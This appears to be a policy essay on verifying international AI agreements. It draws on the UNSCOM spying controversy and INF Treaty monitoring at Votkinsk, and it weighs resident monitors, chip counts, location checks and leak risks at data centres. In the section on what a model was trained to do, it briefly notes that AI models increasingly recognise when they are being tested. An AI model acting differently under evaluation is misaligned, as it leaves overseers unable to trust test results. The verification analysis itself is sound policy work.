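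UNSCOM was also never as independent as Englund wanted, since only governments could supply new leads. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and that they were running out of leads.

Ritter worked closely with the CIA after Englund left. In his 1999 book, he wrote that he and a senior CIA official had organised some of the most complicated inspections, and that CIA paramilitary officers had joined the teams. He also wrote that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with one team during a failed coup in June 1996, and suggested that they might have helped to organise it. CBS News noted in its summary of the book that he did not prove everything he alleged. The book is consistent with his account of 1991, since an inspector can accept an agency's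 help in finding weapons and object when it pursues something else. But it does show that the distinction Englund tried to draw was hard to maintain, even for Ritter, whom Englund had recruited to defend it.

### What American intelligence took from UNSCOM

In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to learn about Saddam Hussein's special security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. Their sources were in the office of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general. The Post, in a passage reproduced by the Institute for Public Accuracy, quoted confidants of Annan who said he had "convincing evidence" of the spying. Annan's spokesman then said that Annan had no evidence "of any kind". In remarks carried by the Global Policy Forum, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had ever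 spied for anyone.

The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It intercepted them intermittently for nearly three years, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. American officials passed on what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. They defended this by saying that the organisations hiding Iraq's weapons also protected its leader.

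The Post published a further, more damaging report that March. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi factories to its Baghdad headquarters. The Post reported that they had hidden antennas in it to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, explains that, unlike the earlier operation, this one was unknown to UNSCOM and had nothing to do with banned weapons. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, all denied knowing about it. The White House and State Department declined to comment directly.

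Some of these reports are better supported than others. The American government admitted that the radio interception took place and that it had kept some of the results. The account of the hidden antennas came from unnamed American officials, though the Post described the antennas in detail. Ritter only suspected CIA involvement in the 1996 coup attempt. Vest and Madsen (1999) warned that the first press accounts barely agreed on which agencies had taken part or how. The New York Times reported that one CIA spy had set up an automatic listening device, while Time reported that several Defense Intelligence Agency officers had planted bugs.

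Vest and Madsen nevertheless concluded that the revelations finally ended UNSCOM. Their effect was probably more limited, because Iraq had banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and all monitoring on 31 October, months before the stories appeared. UNSCOM's staff left Baghdad just before the December air strikes, and Iraq then refused to discuss their return until the UN lifted sanctions. Critics had already accused the United States of interfering in UNSCOM, so suspicion may have contributed to the bans. But Iraq had been hiding weapons since 1991, when, by Ritter's account, Englund and Brock were still resisting the CIA. Iraq would have had reason to obstruct even inspectors it knew to be honest.

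The stories made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. France, Russia and China already wanted milder monitoring, and they could now argue that the existing inspectors had lost credibility. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cites diplomats who said the uproar might also harm other UN disarmament work. Butler announced in February that he would leave when his term ended. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, with France, Russia and China abstaining, according to the Washington Institute.

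### Why monitoring lasted longer at Votkinsk

The most important difference was what each host stood to lose and gain. Knowing how many missiles left Votkinsk could help the United States plan its forces better, but it did not threaten the Russian government's survival. In Iraq, the units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States wanted him gone, so even an inspector who looked only for weapons could learn things that endangered him.

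Russia also benefited from START, which it had accepted voluntarily. It could inspect American missile bases, receive American data and raise complaints in a joint commission, which produced 55 agreements in 15 years, according to the Senate committee. These benefits help explain why Russia tolerated one-sided monitoring at Votkinsk for eight years after its own monitors had left Utah. Once the treaty expired, Russia had no obligation to continue the arrangement and refused to renew it. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States and no American concession that could be withdrawn, and it could hope only for an end to sanctions.

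The host's control over equipment and movement mattered too, but it explains less. Under the INF rules, Soviet officials could examine every piece of American equipment before it went to the portal. A similar right might have exposed the antennas hidden in UNSCOM's video system, or discouraged the Americans from installing them. It would not have protected Iraq from the radio interception, which needed no access to a particular building. UNSCOM also could not have given Iraq the control over inspectors' movements that Soviet escorts had. The Americans at Votkinsk needed to watch one gate for a missile of known size, while UNSCOM was looking for weapons in places that Iraq did not want it to enter. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry for more than a week. If escorts had been formally allowed to do this, Iraq could have moved whatever the inspectors were looking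 for.

UNSCOM's multinational status made the spying more damaging when it became public. Russia always knew that the monitors at Votkinsk worked for the American government and reported to Washington, but UNSCOM's inspectors were supposed to work for the Security Council. When the United States kept part of what it had intercepted, it was using a body that also belonged to other governments, including some that opposed American policy.

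In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The change would have reduced the number of inspectors who also worked for a government. But inspectors would still have needed satellite photographs and intercepted messages to find hidden weapons, and the governments that supplied this intelligence would still have had their own uses for what the inspectors found.

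## Resident monitors at AI data centres and laboratories

No government has publicly agreed to let a rival's monitors live at its AI data centres. But researchers have proposed inspecting such centres since at least 2024, and in autumn 2026 an American AI company began letting outside evaluators work inside it.

The INF Treaty is a good guide only to monitoring by a rival state. A Chinese monitor at an American data centre would be in much the same position as a Soviet inspector at Magna, but the US government has no reason to treat an American evaluator inside an American company as a foreign spy.

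### Proposals for monitoring between states

Developers train their largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, in data centres. The chips are expensive and few companies can make them, so many proposals for verifying an AI treaty start by counting them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency could eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres.

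Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed an arrangement closer to a portal. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips did not leave. They thought this could start immediately if governments allowed access, whereas most of the technical alternatives needed years of research. Cameras would keep watch between visits, whereas Votkinsk had resident inspectors.

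*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of chips over several months, and resident monitors are not among them. Three depend on hardware: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

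*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain kinds of AI research. One is to keep full-time auditors from an international authority inside the organisations most likely to break the ban. Scher's precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the US government, but Scher has in mind a treaty like the one that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit AI training and dangerous research. Under such a treaty, auditors from a rival country could work inside a laboratory, whereas INF inspectors had to stay outside the missile plant.

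According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could inspect data centres now, but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Resident monitors would make monitoring continuous but take even more labour. If 50 data centres each had 30 monitors, the number the INF Treaty allowed at each plant, the inspecting side would need 1,500 people. The host might need as many escorts.

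The United States and China have not agreed to resident monitors at AI sites. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline does not let either country check what the other reports. The think tank IFP has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities.

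### Evaluators inside American companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on each leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei cited the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. His plan treated coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate step, and he noted that their compliance would be hard to verify.

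Anthropic committed to the arrangement at once, and Nolan (2026) reported the news in Fortune on 12 September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. By November the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then made embedded evaluators one of five principles for American legislation.

The US government has moved in a similar direction. Mascellino (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, that President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A White House body called the SI Force later gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

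On 19 November, three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which is not yet law. In their announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise outside checks on companies' work but do not mention evaluators based inside the companies. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, under the discussion draft a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

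Embedded evaluators have far more access than the INF inspectors had. The companies would probably worry most about leaks to competitors, but foreign intelligence services would also have good reason to approach the evaluators. Someone with employee-like access to several companies could be a more valuable recruit than an employee of any one of them. Edward Curran's 1988 concern about recruiters approaching the residents at Votkinsk applies here, even though the evaluators and the company are on the same side.

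### Adapting the INF limits

If a rival state's monitors lived at a data centre, the host would want limits like those in the INF Treaty, some of which would be easy to adapt.

**The veto over named monitors.** A host could keep the right to refuse any proposed resident without giving a reason. The host might find this easier to use than Soviet officials did, because few people understand the most advanced AI work (Scher estimates thousands or tens of thousands), and many of them have published papers or have public employment histories.

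The same scarcity makes the veto easier to abuse. A host that rejected everyone who had worked for a leading developer would exclude many of the people best able to spot cheating. A treaty could cap the number of refusals, but the host might then have to accept someone it had good reason to suspect.

American inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any railcar shorter than 14 metres because an SS-20 would not fit. A size threshold is harder to set for AI accelerators, which are small enough to fit in a backpack. Monitors allowed to open only containers large enough for a full rack, the cabinet that holds the chips, would miss chips that left one at a time, but a threshold low enough to catch a single chip would require them to search almost every parcel and bag. Magna had a milder version of this problem, since the Pershing II stage was small and many more vehicles were therefore open to inspection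 than at Votkinsk.

A register of serial numbers would work better. Monitors would record each chip as it arrived and left, and would need to search declared items only in spot checks. Unlike the INF inspectors, they would have to check traffic in both directions, because a site could break a limit by bringing in undeclared chips.

A treaty would also need a threshold for which sites to monitor. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run, so monitors might have to cover fairly small sites.

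**Inspection of equipment.** The host could examine cameras and electricity meters much as Soviet officials examined American equipment. It would have reason to, because the United States reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's video system in Iraq. Devices that intercept data between chips are much harder to approve. The INF rule was that equipment must be unable to do anything unrelated to inspection, but these devices might be able to record the model itself, so the host would have to trust their software as well as their parts.

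Monitors at a gate outside the perimeter can count hardware going in and out without seeing how the host uses it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar check on data traffic through the uplink, the connection between a data centre and the outside world, without a processor that both sides must trust. This would produce raw evidence of how the site used its chips, which monitors would have to analyse to judge compliance. They would also need to make sure that no other cable left the building, much as the INF inspectors patrolled the fence for other exits.

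The rule that the host must be able to read the data works well for simple reports. A host can easily check a list of serial numbers or a power reading before it leaves the site. A large stream of network data would be much harder to review, and even a short message could conceal another in its digital signature, as Simmons showed.

**Limits on images.** CargoScan could show only two strips of an SS-25's second stage, and Soviet staff could use radiation detectors to check that it kept to its limits. A comparable limit for software would let an AI system review all of a company's code but tell the inspectors only about violations. In Scher's example, the system reports that some code contains a new training algorithm but gives no proprietary details. But Scher notes that inspectors would struggle to confirm that the system reviewed the right code every time and that nobody had tricked or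 sabotaged it.

### What a model was trained to do

Most of these limits would work well for counting chips but would be much less useful if a treaty restricted what developers could train a model to do.

Inspectors at Votkinsk could settle their main question, whether a missile was an SS-20 or an SS-25, by measuring the second stage, which differed by 20 centimetres between the two. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts such measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, with the lack of any comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system in advance. It describes the missiles as differing in their warheads rather than the second stage, but the contrast holds either way.

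Suppose a treaty allowed models for medical research but banned models for cyberattacks. A developer could train either kind on the same chips, for the same number of weeks and with the same amount of electricity, so a monitor at the gate would not be able to tell which kind was being trained.

Testing the finished model would help, but AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Partly for this reason, Scher concludes that test results can show a need for further investigation but cannot settle whether a developer has complied. To learn more, monitors would need to see the training code and data, which are among the things a host most wants to protect.

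Research is even harder to observe from outside, because experiments can be small enough to run almost anywhere. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of those methods with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 accelerators provide.

### What a count of 200 racks reveals

Even a simple count reveals a good deal. Suppose that a monitor counts 200 racks, each with 72 accelerators, the number in some current Nvidia systems. The site has

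200 × 72 = 14,400 accelerators.

Assuming each rack uses 120 kilowatts, the racks together use 24 megawatts. If cooling and other equipment add a quarter, the whole site uses about 30 megawatts.

The monitor can also estimate what the site could train. Assume that each accelerator performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The site then performs 1.44 × 10¹⁹ a second. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. This site would reach it in

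10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 6.9 million seconds, or about 80 days.

Regular counts would also show how fast the host was buying chips. If the host made its own accelerators, a rival that counted them at several sites could estimate the output of the host's chip factories, much as the count at Votkinsk indicated how many SS-25s the plant produced. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so its intelligence agencies would be very interested in such an estimate.

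The host would reveal much less if the monitors reported only whether the site exceeded a declared limit. Suppose the limit is 250 racks, or 18,000 accelerators, and the rival initially thinks any number from 1 to 1,000 racks equally likely. An exact count would give the rival about ten bits of information, while a report that the site is within its limit would give two, because it leaves 250 possibilities. If the next month's report is the same, the rival learns only that the site still has no more than 250 racks.

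This protection depends on a fixed limit. If the rival could choose a new limit for each report, it could ask whether the site had more than 500 racks, then more than 250 or 750, and so on. Ten such questions would reveal the exact number. The limit should also apply to many sites, because a limit set for one site would give the rival an idea of how many racks the host planned to install there.

A short report does not protect the host if a person does the counting, because the monitor would still know that there were 200 racks and could tell an intelligence agency. The INF Treaty's secrecy clause would not have prevented this, since an inspector's own government could authorise him to disclose what he saw. Keeping the number secret would require a sealed device that counts the chips and gives the monitors only the answer. The monitors would then have to trust a count they could not check.

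### Copying what a monitor sees

AI secrets are easier to reuse than missile secrets. An inspector who saw an SS-25 could not have built one from memory, and his government would still have needed factories, materials and years of testing. A rival that learned a better AI training method could try it on chips it already owned. If it obtained a model's weights, the numbers set during training, it could run the model without training it.

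Weights and methods would leak in different ways. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. The file contains 8 × 10¹² bits, which nobody could memorise. Someone with access to a connection carrying ten billion bits a second could send it out in about 13 minutes. If the only way out were a daily report with 256 bits hidden in its signature, sending the file would take more than 80 million years. Strict limits on the data that leaves a site can therefore protect weights very well.

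They are much less effective for methods. A useful training method might fit into 500 characters, or 4,000 bits at eight bits per character. The same daily report could leak it in 16 days, and an expert who understood it could remember it. Scher likewise warns that secrets of this kind are difficult to protect, since many of them amount to very little information.

The difference from missiles is one of degree, however. In 1990 Soviet officials worried that X-rays would reveal details of the SS-25's design, and American engineers could presumably have learned something from those details. Scher reports that many AI ideas do well in small experiments but fail at larger scale, so a rival might need expensive tests before it could use even a good one.

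But this can also make a leak more valuable. If a monitor learned which of a hundred published ideas the host used in its largest models, the rival could skip most of the tests, though this would probably not save much time. Scher suggests that the open-source community may be only several months behind the leading developers, in which case many secrets would soon lose their value. Stolen weights could do more lasting harm by giving a dangerous model to people outside the treaty.

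Copying also makes it harder to verify compliance. Each missile that left Votkinsk was a single object, so the inspectors could count it. A developer can send copies of a model out over a cable without moving any chips. To verify a treaty that limited who could have a model, inspectors would therefore need to monitor a site's network connections as well as its gate.

The strength of the copying objection depends on where the monitors work. The objection is a strong reason not to give a rival's monitors the employee-like access that Amodei proposes for evaluators in American companies. It is weak against monitors who count chips at a gate, because they would have little chance to see training methods or weights.

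### Replacing residents with devices

Remote checks could avoid much of the problem by reducing the number of foreigners on site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. It also describes a new, non-invasive way to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message.

The location check depends on the speed of light. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a chip a request and receives the reply ten milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of that key as the main weakness, because another device with the key could reply in the chip's place.

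Belfield describes another proposed check, which would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that a chip was busy, possibly with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the work itself.

A host could also account for how its chips were used. Over 30 days, the 14,400 accelerators in the example have about 10.4 million chip-hours available. If the host proves what its chips were doing for 98 per cent of that time, about 207,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for 7.5 × 10²³ operations. That is less than a hundredth of the 10²⁶ needed for a very large training run, so the check would be good at ruling one out. But Barnett estimated that about half of the new methods each took around 10²¹ operations or less, and the unexplained 2 per cent would be enough for more than 700 experiments of that size.

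These checks work only if both sides trust the equipment. The host may fear that a foreign manufacturer has hidden something in a device, while the inspecting party may fear that the host has altered it, since the device is in the host's building. Baker and colleagues listed untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features built into chips, and expected that a state could get round all three kinds of hardware check until researchers made substantial progress.

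One answer is to put a secure processor beside each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The uplink method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would avoid part of the problem because neither side would have to trust the other's processor.

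Until both sides trust such devices, people will have to install them, check their seals and make sure nobody bypasses them. CargoScan at Votkinsk likewise needed Americans to run it and Soviet staff to check it. Residents at AI sites could do this work without learning much about the host's models. At first, devices are more likely to change what residents do, and reduce their number, than to make them unnecessary.

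Neither residents nor devices at declared sites would find a secret data centre, and the INF portals had the same limitation. Scher considers finding secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research, and relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to solve it.

### Choosing the monitors

An AI monitoring agency would face a similar shortage of experts to the one that led OSIA to hire from intelligence posts. Many of the people who understand large AI systems work for the companies that build them, and some others work for intelligence agencies. A host would have reason to worry about monitors from either background, because a competitor's former employee might recognise a valuable method as quickly as an intelligence officer would.

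The simplest way to reduce the risk is to use experts only where the work requires them. Monitors at a gate need to read serial numbers, inspect seals and notice undeclared cables. Technicians and electrical engineers could do most of this, just as Hughes contractors did much of the daily work at Votkinsk. Such monitors would also be less likely than the experts to understand any secrets they happened to see.

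The monitors' lack of expertise would make some kinds of cheating easier. A technician might not notice that a host had put a powerful accelerator in the case of a weaker one. The agency could keep a few specialists at home and send them when a dispute arose, as both governments did during the X-ray dispute of 1990. The host would know why they were coming and could arrange escorts for a few days.

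The monitors could instead work for an international body. Scher gives the example of a technical organisation staffed by representatives of some of the treaty's members. This might reassure countries that distrust both Washington and Beijing, but it would not guarantee independence, as UNSCOM showed. An international body would probably also need intelligence from its members to find secret data centres, and those governments would expect to hear what its inspectors found.

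A ban on former intelligence officers would therefore have limited value. It would exclude useful people, and intelligence agencies could still question monitors who had never worked for them. A more practical rule, which the INF Treaty lacked, would require monitors to declare past work for intelligence agencies and AI companies, and would make a false declaration grounds for expulsion.

The agency would also have to protect its monitors from recruitment by the host. A recruited monitor could reveal which seals the team checked and when nobody was watching the cameras. Scher suggests research into lie detection for questioning people who might know about secret AI projects, but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Random polygraph tests would therefore be a weak safeguard for monitors too. Regular rotation would give recruiters less time, and a worried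 monitor could report to a counterintelligence officer outside the site commander's control.
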